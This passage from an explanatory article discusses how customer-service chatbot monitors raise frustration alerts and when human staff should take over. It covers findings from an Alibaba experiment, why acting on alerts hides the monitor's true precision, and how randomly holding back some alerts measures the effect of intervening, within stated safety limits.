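| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The durations differ from the paper's percentages because those percentages come directly from the coefficients of a logarithmic model, which are inaccurate as percentages when the changes are large.

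Wang and colleagues conclude that early takeovers work better. Frustration alerts came later in the chat, and the workers who answered them sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers, perhaps because they saw little hope of saving the chat. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because Alibaba randomized which workers used the AI system, not the alerts or their timing. The researchers matched chats on things such as the problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but a customer who later becomes angry may still differ from one who starts out the same way and doesn't.

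Chats that the bot finished alone got ratings nearly as low as those with frustration alerts, even though customers in the bot-only chats were no more likely to come back. Much of the drop in ratings may reflect how customers felt about the bot rather than the late takeover. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that the takeovers after frustration alerts left problems unsolved.

**A log entry** doesn't help the current customer, but it can't annoy anyone either. It suits a forecast too weak to justify an interruption, and it is a sensible way to start with a new monitor. If the refund team only logs the alerts for a month, the team can see how every flagged conversation ends. A safety risk or a plainly false statement needs action even during that month.

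### What nobody sees after stepping in

Once the team acts on alerts, it can no longer see how those conversations would have ended without help. If a flagged conversation goes well, either the alert was false or the help worked.

Suppose the monitor raises 1,000 alerts, and 600 of those conversations would fail without help. The team acts on every alert and rescues 300 of those 600, so the other 300 fail. In the records, only 30% of the alerts are followed by a failure, although the monitor's true precision was 60%. The monitor's measured precision falls further as the team rescues more conversations.

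Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The prefixes that set off the alerts now mostly carry the label "succeeded", so the new model learns to associate the warning signs with success. It raises fewer alerts, the team rescues fewer conversations, and failures increase again.

One remedy is to leave a random sample of the alerts unanswered. In the next example, the team acts on 80% of the 1,000 alerts and only logs the rest.

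| | Alerts | Conversations that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team stepped in | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Log entry only | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The second row shows the monitor's true precision. The difference between the rows shows that stepping in prevented failure in 30% of flagged conversations, give or take about 8 percentage points. To retrain the monitor, the team can leave out the 800 conversations it changed and count each of the other 200 five times, so that flagged conversations keep their proper share of the data.

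The team has to choose at random which alerts to hold back, and each choice should cover the whole conversation. If the team ignores an alert at turn four but acts on another at turn five, it still won't see how the conversation would have ended on its own. Staff shouldn't see the held-back alerts, or they may step in anyway. Neither the Alibaba experiment nor *EduWild* held back alerts in this way, and Baidya and colleagues measured only the alerts, not the effect of acting on them.

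To learn this, the team left 200 alerts unanswered. Acting on them would have rescued about 60 more conversations. That loss may be acceptable if a failure means that a customer has to write again, and if the team doesn't yet know whether its clarifying question helps or annoys people. Leaving alerts unanswered isn't acceptable when someone may be suicidal, when a reply contains dangerous medical advice, or when the failure could cause a serious loss that the team can't undo. The team also shouldn't leave a known falsehood uncorrected for an experiment. If the policy check shows that the bot has promised 60 days, the shop should tell the customer the real deadline every time.

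In such cases, the team can randomly choose between two responses it believes are safe, such as an immediate handover and a corrected reply followed by an offer to speak to a person. This shows which response works better, but not what would have happened if the team hadn't stepped in. To study that, the team can continue copies of the conversation with a simulated user, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, although a simulated customer may react differently from a real one to a false promise or its correction.
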